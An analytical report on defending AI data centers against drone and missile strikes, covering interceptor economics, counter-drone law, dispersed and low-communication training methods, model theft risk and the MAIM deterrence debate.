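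Moscow's experience resembles the first example. Only about 10 percent of the drones from the company that supplies Ukraine's attacks on the city reached their targets, but drones still hit the city's refinery twice in June 2026. Some of the other 90 percent probably crashed or got lost rather than being stopped by the defenders.

Even the American military could not stop every attack. Through August 2026, more than 115 drone or missile strikes claimed by Iran or its allied militias damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites with American equipment, according to an Associated Press analysis cited in Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). The count excludes failed attacks, so it can't be used to calculate an interception rate.

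A data center can survive a drone getting through its defenses. At the Vladimir site, drones hit five of the nine buildings, but Yandex says its supercomputer there survived. Owners can combine air defense with blast protection to limit the damage from drones that get through, although even limited damage can interrupt a whole training cluster.

### The price of drones and of interceptors

Public estimates put the cost of a Shahed-type drone at roughly $20,000 to $50,000. The newest interceptor for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million. Twenty drones at $35,000 each cost $700,000, while firing one Patriot interceptor at each would cost $80 million, more than a hundred times as much. The ratio is even higher for the much cheaper drones used in Operation Spiderweb.

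Interceptor drones have made it cheaper to shoot down attacking drones. Ukrainian models cost a few thousand dollars in 2025, less than the drones they chase. Defenders could use three against each attacking drone and still spend less than the attacker. The full cost of the defense would be higher, because it includes radar and crews on duty day and night.

These comparisons leave out the value of what the defense protects. If the owners of Stargate UAE write off its $30 billion cost over five years, the site loses $500 million in value every month, whether or not it is running. Spending $80 million on missiles is therefore worthwhile if it has at least a 16 percent chance of preventing a month-long closure. It would not be worth spending that much to protect a $10 million warehouse.

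The defender of such a site can therefore afford to spend more on missiles than the attacker spends on drones, but it may still run out of missiles. Lockheed Martin delivered only about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025. The company whose drones Ukraine uses against Moscow could build that many drones in six days. Governments also want the missiles for cities, air bases and power stations, so even a rich AI company can't count on getting any. Cheap interceptors and strong buildings are therefore more important than one would expect from the site's value alone.

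### Who may stop a drone over a private site?

Private companies in the United States have to protect their own sites but generally may not interfere with drones above them, according to CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped*. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a crime, and jamming one can break communications laws.

Since 2018, the Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security have had the power to stop threatening drones at certain protected sites. In December 2025, Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which widened that power and extended it to state and local police. The state and local authority expires at the end of 2031, according to *SAFER SKIES Act Gives States Power To Block Drone Risks* (Arellano, 2026).

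The rules for local police took effect in July 2026. Only officers and employees of a law enforcement or prison agency can get a certificate, which excludes contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). An officer who wants to jam, seize or destroy drones needs a two-week course at an FBI center in Alabama. Before acting, the officer must decide there is a credible threat, and the response must be proportionate. A site such as a power plant can get a standing plan for up to a year, so the police do not need new approval for each operation.

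By July 1, 2026, the FBI center had trained 61 officers from 46 of the roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States, giving priority to cities that hosted World Cup matches. *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026) reports that 29 governors asked for more training in October. Response time is also a problem. A drone launched a few kilometers away arrives within minutes, so a trained officer with approved equipment has to be at the data center already.

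Owners are unsure which sensors they may legally use to detect drones. Radar and cameras are clearly allowed, but sensors that pick up a drone's radio signals might break wiretapping laws. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, argue on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the July rule made the legality of these sensors less clear and could discourage companies from using them. They want the government to state that collecting a drone's position and speed for security is legal.

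In May 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed letting owners of important sites apply to it directly for restrictions on drone flights. They now need a government sponsor, according to the law firm Venable (2026). DroneLife (2026) reports that sites in the information technology sector could apply, so data centers might qualify. But the National Law Review points out that a restriction would give owners no power to stop a drone that violated it. The restriction would still keep most hobbyists away, which would make a hostile drone easier to recognize.

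A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would go further and let certified private operators disrupt, seize or destroy threatening drones. Homeland Security would choose the sites, which would have to include at least nuclear plants, key substations and power grid control centers. A data center would be covered only if the department added it. Without such a law, an American owner could buy Impact Drones' interceptors but probably couldn't lawfully launch them.

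In Europe too, jamming or shooting down drones is mostly a job for the state, and each country has its own rules. After the drone sightings of 2025, several governments moved to give soldiers or police more freedom to act. Lithuania's parliament made it easier for the army to shoot down drones that enter the country's airspace, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot them down, and Britain announced plans for new powers around military bases. None of these measures gave private data center owners the same power. Owners can still strengthen their buildings, which is the subject of *Aizsardzība pret bezpilota lidaparātu sistēmām*, a handbook from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

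Russia had a similar ban. Lukatsky says the government relaxed it only recently, and that private companies have no specialists who could run an air defense system. Permission alone would therefore not protect Russian sites for some time.

### Who would pay?

Russian owners will pay for most of the nets and walls, and their customers will pay through higher prices. The digital ministry planned to work out by the end of 2026 how to support building data centers in the regions, including through subsidized loans. Sources told Kommersant that full protection for a large site would cost at least "hundreds of millions," without giving a currency. If they meant rubles, each 100 million would be a little over $1 million, a small sum for a large data center but one that may be too much for a local hosting company.

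American owners would also pay for their own walls. Cotton's bill would set aside $250 million over five years to help infrastructure operators buy counter-drone systems, shared among all the sites that Homeland Security designates. By comparison, 5 percent of the cost of one $30 billion campus is $1.5 billion. The SAFER SKIES Act lets local police use some existing federal grants to buy equipment.

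Companies can't realistically provide missile defense, so governments would have to supply it and choose which sites to protect. Gulf states have long protected refineries and desalination plants this way. The analyst Jesse Marks, whom Jones quotes, argues that data centers there need the same protection, and that the practical question is whether governments include them in existing air defenses or leave them out as commercial property.

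Russia's defense ministry has promised to help, but Averyanov asked how many of the country's roughly 250 data centers the ministry could cover. A government that cared mainly about advanced AI would have an easier choice, because frontier training takes place at far fewer sites. It could put air defenses around the few largest sites and rely on nets, walls and local police at the rest.

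## Does spreading computing over many sites protect it?

Dispersal (spreading computing, data or spare capacity over many sites) protects stored data very well. It also protects online services if the owner has paid for enough spare capacity. Training large AI models is harder to disperse because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Researchers have found ways to train with far less communication, but their published tests used much less compute than training the leading models requires.

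### Copies of data

Data is easy to protect because a copy is as good as the original. This is true even of an advanced AI model, which consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

The location of the copies matters more than their number. The zones of an AWS region are so close together that an attacker who can reach one can probably reach them all. A more distant copy is safer but slower to update. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fiber, so waiting for a copy that far away to confirm each change to a database adds at least 10 milliseconds per change. If the database doesn't wait, an attack might wipe out the last few seconds of records.

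Some governments are considering smaller, dispersed data centers instead of giant ones, partly because civilian and military data now share the same buildings, according to a Rest of World article quoted in *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures*. The article also discusses "data embassies," which are servers that a government keeps in a friendly country but under its own laws.

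### Services and spare capacity

A service needs computers as well as data, and spreading those computers over several zones protects it less against attacks than against unrelated failures. If each of the three zones in a cloud region failed on one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, two would fail on the same day about once in 900 years. But an attack can disable several zones together, as Iranian drones did when they took down two of the three zones in the UAE in one morning.

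Redundancy worked better in Bahrain, where the region kept running after it lost its first zone. That gave most customers time to move out before the second failed. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* cites a Financial Times report that another drone hit an Amazon site there on April 1.

The surviving sites also need enough spare computers. If a service runs on *n* equal sites and has to survive the loss of *k* of them, the other *n − k* must carry the whole load. The owner therefore needs spare capacity equal to *k/(n − k)* times the normal load.

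| Number of equal sites | Extra capacity to survive losing one | Extra capacity to survive losing two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | impossible |
| 3 | 50% | 200% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% |

A region with three zones would need three times the capacity it normally uses to keep running normally after losing two. With ten sites, it would need only a quarter more than it normally uses to survive the loss of two. Dispersal therefore reduces the spare capacity needed, but only if an attacker who can reach two of the sites can't reach the rest.

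MiroHost, the Ukrainian company that lost its Kyiv data center in September, had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia before the attack, and only about one in 20 of its customers was affected, according to Stokel-Walker. Olshansky, its president, said the company had in effect doubled its available capacity to prepare for an attack. He thinks two copies are always better than a single copy, however well protected.

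It is hard to know how much the reserve contributed to this success, because the result also depends on how many customers were using the Kyiv site. MiroHost is also small enough to rent a second set of computers abroad. Yandex would have found that much harder, and Amazon could hardly do it.

MiroHost's backup sites were in NATO countries, so Russia would have had to attack the alliance to destroy them. Yandex also had several large data centers, but Ukrainian drones hit three of them within four days. Putting a backup site in another country can protect it better than putting it far away, as long as the attacker wants to keep that country out of the war.

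Russian companies now want backup sites abroad for similar reasons. TechRadar reported that Yevgeny Svidersky of the cloud provider ITGlobal.com told Kommersant that companies were looking for sites that don't share a network or power supply with their main data center. Two other industry sources said some companies had already started moving work abroad, but the scale is unclear. Another called this geographic backup rather than relocation. Russian officials have also considered putting AI computing facilities in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

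Kazakhstan probably offers more protection than Belarus. It is neutral in the war, whereas Belarus borders Ukraine and let Russia invade from its territory in 2022.

Doug Madory of the cybersecurity company Infoblox told *Scientific American* that cloud providers offer ways to spread work over several regions, but that many customers skip them because of the cost and technical complexity.

### Why training chips wait for each other

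Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide up training. Several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes a different part of a batch of data and calculates how the weights should change to improve the model. The groups average these changes, make the same update and begin the next batch.

A long training run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. Normally no group can continue until all have finished, so one failed or slow machine can hold up the whole run (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2026).

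The groups also have to exchange a lot of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training a model with 671 billion weights, the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, over home internet connections. If the computers exchanged every update in full, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

A developer that wants to train at several distant sites can build much faster links or make the sites communicate less.

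### Linking distant campuses

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates the cost of linking 23 data centers across the eastern United States for a hypothetical training run drawing 10 gigawatts, about eight times the capacity of Colossus 2. The network would use 4,800 km of fiber and cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Processing a batch would take about five seconds and exchanging the results less than a quarter of a second, so the run would be at most 5 percent slower than on one campus. But each link would have to carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a major transatlantic cable.

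No company has built anything of that size, but several have trained models at more than one location. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. In 2025, Nvidia tested a similar method with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI.

Microsoft has linked large AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, GeekWire reports. Microsoft's AI network gained 120,000 miles of fiber in a year, according to TechInformed. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes a network of sites that supports a single training job.

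Spreading computing over many sites doesn't necessarily mean that every site takes part in every step. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network that assigns several kinds of work, including early training, fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. One site could produce data while another trains the model, which requires much less communication than having both update the same weights.

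Distance can slow training even with a fast connection. A simulation by the fiber maker Corning, *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), found that signal delays between sites tens to hundreds of kilometers apart can leave chips idle for a significant share of the time. Delays have little effect in Epoch AI's example because a signal crosses the network in 24 milliseconds, while each batch takes five seconds. They would matter more if each batch took less time.

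Linking sites in this way can make a training run easier to interrupt. Dispersal protects the run only if engineers can quickly continue it on the remaining sites when others fail. If each of 23 sites were offline 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be working at once only 79 percent of the time. A run that needed every site would stop during the other 21 percent.

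### Training with less communication

DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results. This cuts communication by a factor of 500, with a small loss of quality that grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has about the same effect as reducing the compute by a factor of 1.5.

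The newer Decoupled DiLoCo also lets sites keep working without waiting for each other. A central program combines results from whichever sites are ready, leaving out any that are offline, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that comes back online receives the current model and rejoins the run.

Google's researchers tested this by simulating a system of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year. With the chips divided into eight groups, the system used 88 percent of its capacity for useful work. Standard training used 58 percent, even when it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure.

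In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reports that models trained with the new method scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks, averaging 64.1 percent compared with 64.4 percent for standard training. The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods.

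The simulated failures were frequent but scattered, whereas an attack could close a whole site for weeks. The method should still help. A project that lost one of eight equal sites for six weeks would lose about five days of work, compared with the full six weeks if it had only one campus.

Other groups have trained larger models over the public internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model trained by up to 20 participants at a time, who were free to join and leave. The participants alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging heavily compressed results for about 70 seconds, so their chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a smaller model trained over the internet in 2024, the figure was about 82 percent.

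Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on a broad knowledge test (67.1 percent to 65.6) and lower on a common-sense test (80.6 to 84.3). But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training at many sites.

Lidin and colleagues describe their training run as the largest globally distributed one of its kind. *DiLoCoX* (2025) had already reported training a model with 107 billion weights over a 1-gigabit network, so their claim probably depends on what counts as globally distributed.

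*GeoMesh* (2026) reported less encouraging results. It used four sets of chips, not all alike, and imitated the connections between data centers in South Africa, Brazil, western Europe and Norway. When the sites waited for each other, the chips were idle up to 86.7 percent of the time. When they didn't wait, the model was less accurate after the same amount of training data.

| Test or estimate | Setting | Cost in speed or quality |
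|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, reported by Lidin and colleagues | 10 billion weights, up to 14 groups of chips on the internet | Chips computing about 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion weights, up to 20 participants on the internet | Chips computing about 94.5% of the time; mixed benchmark results |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, Douillard | Models of up to 12 billion weights | 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for standard training |
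| *GeoMesh* | Four sets of chips on imitated long-distance links | Chips idle up to 86.7% of the time, or lower accuracy |
| Epoch AI's calculation | 72 trillion weights, 23 linked sites | At most 5% slower |

Training over long distances works, but how well depends heavily on the method and equipment. None of the real runs came close to the size of a leading project. Covenant-72B's 20 participants each needed at least eight chips, for a total of at least 160, while Colossus 2 has the equivalent of well over a million.

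In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained on computers linked over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models. The compute used for this kind of training was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but Epoch AI doubted that independent groups could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A large developer wouldn't face this shortage, because it could use the same methods to train across its own campuses.

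Some newer training methods are also easier to spread over many sites. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the model. The chips that generate answers can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for each new one. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 scattered groups of chips this way, and generating answers took four times as much compute as updating the model. As developers do more reinforcement learning, they could move more of the work away from their main campuses.

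### Why developers still build giant campuses

Epoch AI estimates that the 86 sites its database covered by September 2026 had 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The database now covers 99 sites, and the five largest have 28 percent of the combined power capacity for computing hardware at those sites. If the five have a similar share of the sites' compute, they have roughly an eighth of the world's total.

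The five sites belong to five different companies, so computing is probably more concentrated within individual projects than across the world. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute doesn't go to the companies developing the most advanced models. A country could therefore have a lot of computing left after an attack even if its leading developer had lost most of its own.

AI compute is more concentrated by owner than by location. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Companies with that many chips could spread them widely.

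The figures are less informative about China. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to limited public information rather than to where companies are building. China's compute could be more dispersed than it looks, or concentrated at sites that outsiders haven't found.

The largest sites are still growing. Epoch AI expects one campus due in January 2028 to have about 2.5 times as much compute as Colossus 2 has now.

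Developers have practical reasons to prefer one large campus. Engineers can manage the chips more easily, and the owner doesn't need permits and skilled workers in several states. A single campus can also run any training method, whereas dispersed sites would be less useful if the next important method needed more communication between sites.

Limits on power supply give developers a reason to spread computing over several sites. When Epoch AI searched for unused capacity at American gas power plants, it found at most about 800 MW at any one plant. Requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI still expects developers to build the largest campuses they can, and to disperse a training run mainly when they need more than 10 GW.

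Data centers rarely need to be near their customers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a language model takes far longer to write an answer than the answer takes to cross the world. Developers choosing a site care more about gas supplies and simpler permits.

Developers who spread out their sites to find power may not gain much protection from attack. Google has clusters of several campuses around Omaha and Columbus, according to *Data Centers 2026*. Campuses that close together can share fast connections, but an enemy able to strike one could probably strike its neighbors on the same night. Owners who wanted protection would have to put the sites farther apart and pay for spare capacity.

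### More sites to guard, more places to steal from

Spreading computing over many sites makes each one less important, but each is still expensive to lose. At Epoch AI's prices, each of the 23 data centers in its example would cost about $10 billion, including servers. Every site would need guards, nets and drone detection, and no government is likely to have enough air defense missiles to protect them all. An attacker could look for the least protected site, but destroying it would remove only about 4 percent of the project's compute.

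The connections between sites can also fail. *SPICE* (2026), a training method in which sites send small updates to many others, keeps much of its speed when connections slow briefly. Sites that exchange results every 20 minutes can also tolerate a brief interruption, but a run that exchanges results every five seconds can tolerate much less delay.

Theft may be the more serious risk. In Decoupled DiLoCo, every group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, so a run at eight sites gives a thief eight places to steal it from. If each site had a 2 percent chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be about 15 percent. The real risks wouldn't be fully independent, because the sites would probably share staff and security software, but a theft at the weakest site could still expose the whole model.

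Developers can reduce this risk by splitting the model so that no site holds all of it. The company Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model over the internet this way. But the sites have to exchange intermediate results throughout training, and losing one site removes part of the model until another site can load a copy of it.

A developer that spreads its training over many sites to survive drone strikes could make theft easier, and theft is probably more likely than a drone strike.

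## Would better-protected data centers weaken deterrence?

Better protection weakens the threat that MAIM relies on, because it makes a drone strike on a data center less likely to be worth its risks. But it doesn't always make the data center safer, since a rival that fears the project enough may use missiles instead, or strike before the defenses are finished. Strategists therefore disagree about whether AI developers should protect their sites against other states at all.

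### When is a strike worth the risk?

A threat to strike is credible only if the attacker would gain more by carrying it out than by doing nothing. In its simplest form, the condition is:

chance of success × value of the delay > cost of the strike + chance of retaliation × harm from retaliation

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a rival values the delay at 100, the strike uses resources worth 5, and retaliation would do harm worth 200. If the strike has an 80 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of provoking retaliation, the expected gain is 80 and the expected loss is 5 + 0.3 × 200, or 65, so the rival can expect a net gain of 15 from striking.

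The owner then hardens the site, which cuts the chance of success to 50 percent. The expected gain falls to 50 while the expected cost stays at 65, so the strike no longer pays. The rival could get back to 80 percent with a heavier weapon, such as a missile. But if a missile strike has a 60 percent chance of provoking retaliation, the expected cost rises to 125, well above the gain of 80. (This generously assumes that the missile costs no more than the drones.)

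Hardening works in this example only because the rival values the delay at 100. A government that expected the project to end its independence might value a delay at several times that. The table shows the rival's best choice for different values of the delay, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Value of the delay to the rival | Exposed site | Hardened site |
|---|---|---|
| Below 81 | No strike | No strike |
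| 81 to 130 | Drones | No strike |
| 130 to 200 | Drones | Drones, with a lower chance of success |
| Above 200 | Drones | Missiles |

Hardening therefore stops a moderately worried rival but not a terrified one. MAIM is a theory about governments that fear for their survival, so hardening alone would not stop the rivals it describes.

The formula also makes the decision look more precise than it would be, because a nuclear war has no sensible value on this scale and both sides would be guessing at every number. But the formula shows what a defender can change. Walls, nets and air defense reduce the chance of success, dispersal reduces the value of hitting any one site, and a promise to hit back raises the chance of retaliation.

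### Missiles, cyberattacks and early strikes

A rival that can no longer use drones may also switch to a milder attack. Suppose a cyberattack has a 35 percent chance of success, a 10 percent chance of provoking retaliation, and a cost of 5. Its expected gain is 35 and its expected cost is 25, leaving a surplus of 10. The rival preferred drones when the site was exposed because a drone strike left a surplus of 15. Once the owner has hardened the site, the cyberattack is the better choice. Most people would consider that an improvement, since a cyberattack is much less likely to kill anyone.

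Protecting the computers first could have the opposite effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI projects to become harder to hack, partly because developers could use many AIs to find and fix software flaws. Better surveillance could also make covert sabotage harder. If hacking and covert sabotage both became impractical, a rival could threaten a project only with missiles, a situation they call "dangerously unstable."

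Missile strikes would be especially dangerous between China and the United States. According to Delaney, China apparently can't launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. An American president would have to decide how to respond without knowing whether the missiles were nuclear, so the 60 percent chance of retaliation in the example could be much too low.

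MIRI also suggests that a rival that can only delay the project may have to threaten things unrelated to AI to make the developer stop. That would replace deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, which strategists often consider less stable and more likely to escalate. Hardening data centers would increase the pressure to make such threats, because it makes denial more difficult.

A rival that sees the owner hardening a site also has a reason to strike before the work is done. In the first example, the rival gains 15 by attacking the exposed site but loses 15 by attacking the hardened one. Suppose the rival isn't yet sure the project is dangerous and will find out only after the site is hardened. If the project turns out to be harmless, delaying it is worth nothing.

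Striking now makes sense if the rival is more than about 81 percent sure of the danger, because 0.81 × 0.8 × 100 is roughly 65. If the buildings were going to stay exposed, the rival would do better to wait and attack later with better information, but the owner's plan to harden the site takes away that option.

Higher stakes make early strikes more tempting. A rival that values the delay at 200 would still gain by attacking the hardened site, but it would gain more by striking early if it were more than 52 percent sure of the danger. Few governments are likely to be even that sure of a forecast that experts dispute. Still, the calculation shows why slow, visible protection is the most provocative kind. An underground site takes years to build, and a rival can watch the work on satellite images for much of that time.

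### The case for leaving data centers exposed

MAIM's proponents compare the restraint they want to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended areas with 100 interceptors each, and a later protocol cut the number of areas to one. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might have felt safe enough to strike first, so both agreed to remain vulnerable.

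By analogy, states would agree not to put their AI projects out of each other's reach. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of an international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or submarines. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford's article, suggested that states might also agree to keep their computing concentrated, even when new methods let them spread it out.

The analogy has a serious weakness. The treaty helped preserve each country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas a ban on hardened data centers would preserve each country's ability to attack first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, says that MAIM reverses Cold War logic for this reason. In his view, peace during the Cold War rested on the certainty of retaliation, and neither side lived under a constant threat of preemption.

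Hendrycks and Khoja answer such objections by saying that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation and that critics shouldn't judge it by the assumptions behind nuclear deterrence. This defense is fair, but it makes the treaty a weaker precedent. If AI deterrence works differently from nuclear deterrence, a treaty that helped stabilize nuclear deterrence may not do the same for AI.

Limits on data center defenses would also be harder to verify than limits on missile defense. Missile defense requires large radars and specialized interceptors that are hard to mistake for anything else. Walls, nets and guards protect a data center from burglars and terrorists as well as from drones, so inspectors would have trouble deciding which of them violated an agreement.

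MAIM's proponents also want companies to build large data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that the sites should be separate from important military and civilian infrastructure. A strike would then do less harm, which would also make it more likely. If remote siting cut the chance of retaliation in the example from 30 to 20 percent, the expected cost of a strike would fall from 65 to 45. That is less than the expected gain of 50 from striking the hardened site, so the attacker would again have reason to strike. People who think the threat of strikes keeps the peace will welcome this, but companies choosing where to build might not.

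Transparency is the least controversial of the proposals. Barnett and Scher explain that under a regime of mutual sabotage, rivals must detect a dangerous project and respond within its breakout time, the time a state would need to secretly exceed the permitted level of AI. Inspections would help with detection. Barnett and Scher cite as a precedent the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries flew unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory. States could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling some data centers or chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships after the Washington treaty of 1922.

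Barnett and Scher write that for deterrence to work, AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their technology from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. Such a middle level might exist for computer security, because a major intelligence service can break into systems that most criminals can't.

A middle level of protection is much harder to find for small drones, because a terrorist group could afford the same cheap quadcopters that Ukraine used in Operation Spiderweb. A defense that stopped the group's drones would also stop many of a rival state's. A government that chose to keep its sites exposed to a rival's small drones would also expose them to anyone else who bought some.

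### The case for protecting them

The threat of terrorism alone might justify some protection. Any government would also struggle to explain to voters why it had forbidden a company to put nets over a $30 billion site in order to keep it vulnerable to attack by a foreign power.

Ordinary wars are another reason to protect data centers. Balents (2026) argues in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* that after Iran's attacks on Amazon, the data center industry can no longer describe itself as neutral commercial infrastructure. An owner in Abu Dhabi or Kyiv has to protect its buildings whether or not anyone is racing to build superintelligence.

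These attacks also make it harder to tell why a developer is hardening its data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a developer that hardens its project while rejecting negotiations and demands for transparency would give rivals ample evidence of belligerent intentions. That inference was more convincing in 2025, when few owners had any other reason to expect an armed attack. Since then, the UAE has considered underground data centers because of Iranian drones, and Russia has recommended them for its most important sites because of Ukrainian drones. Neither country is likely to be hiding an attempt to build superintelligence, so a rival that treated every new underground data center as a sign of one would often be wrong.

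Protection could also limit the damage from a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that wrongly believes a particular data center is being used to train its opponent's most advanced system, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. The state considers firing missiles at the site to keep its threat credible. A government that expected its AI industry to survive such an attack would have less reason to respond immediately, before anyone knew what had happened.

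Mazarr builds a whole strategy on this idea and calls it Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.
- The United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI programs and on accidents and misuse.
- It invests enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
- It makes its AI industry and the rest of society much harder to disrupt. For data centers, this includes hiding and dispersing equipment, hardening sites, defending them actively and keeping spare capacity.

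He considers the fourth part the most important. Part of the aim is that an attacker could never expect to escape retaliation.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however the race goes. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

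The two sides disagree mainly about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances that reach some fields much earlier than others. He thinks many of the benefits will take years to become real power, because scientists have to test discoveries and factories have to make products. On that view, no single moment would justify a strike, and making data centers more resilient would weaken deterrence only slightly. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a lead of months could quickly become decisive, a country that had promised not to attack would have few options left against a well-protected rival.

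Mazarr also notes that most reports suggest Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden strategic defeat. That makes a strike unlikely for now, but he accepts that this could change if one dramatic advance seemed to threaten either country.

### Objections to MAIM and the replies to them

Four of the many objections to MAIM bear directly on whether a state could use the threat of a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja have replied to all four.

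**Unclear red lines.** MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three are about the red line. A developer must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, rivals must be able to monitor it, and both sides must be able to communicate it clearly. MIRI thinks fully automated AI research, the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, comes dangerously late. Developers also approach that line gradually, with each new model taking over a little more of the research, so perhaps no single step will seem to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. A rival also couldn't just watch for a special kind of model, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too.

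Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be precise. Much of the law relies on vague words such as "reasonable" and still affects how people behave. States could clear up doubts through continuing talks, and if the talks failed, a mild act of sabotage would warn the developer that it had gone too far. They concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" wouldn't work. As an example, Delaney notes that nobody has spelled out exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before NATO shot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would.

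This reply is more convincing for mild sabotage than for strikes. A judge who decides what is reasonable hears both sides, and a higher court can correct a mistake. A government that bombed a data center would be judging its own case, and it couldn't undo the attack if it had misunderstood.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could conceal an AI project underground or spread it over many sites. Even when a project is visible, outsiders may not be able to tell how dangerous it is. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a state could miss a real advance, or it could mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage a harmless project.

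False alarms could be common. Suppose a rival watches 20 large data centers, one of which houses a dangerous project. Its spies have a 90 percent chance of recognizing the dangerous project and a 10 percent chance of wrongly raising the alarm about each harmless data center. On average, they raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so each alarm has only about a 32 percent chance of being correct. To reach the 81 percent certainty that an early strike required in the first example, they would have to cut the chance of a false alarm at each harmless data center from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

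Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to reduce the danger by verifying the location of AI chips and inspecting data centers with the help of AI. MIRI considers this argument circular because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win the right to inspect, but can't tell when to carry out the threat without inspections.

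An accepted practice of sabotage would probably make governments quicker to act on a mistaken fear, though Hendrycks and Khoja are right that rivals would spy on each other and fear the worst even without it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would study the other's research with near paranoia.

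**Threats against a nuclear power.** According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might cause a serious delay, but even that would have to reach several dozen sites. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim can deter the strike by threatening retaliation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile attack would be worse. Chinese leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war.

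Wildeford and Delaney therefore describe an alternative in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects, and makes their progress hard for rivals to assess. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements. In the first example, the strike is no longer worthwhile if the chance of retaliation rises from 30 to 38 percent. A government might achieve that increase with a public statement, which costs much less than a bunker. But the other side may not believe a promise to go to war over a data center, just as it may not believe a threat to attack one.

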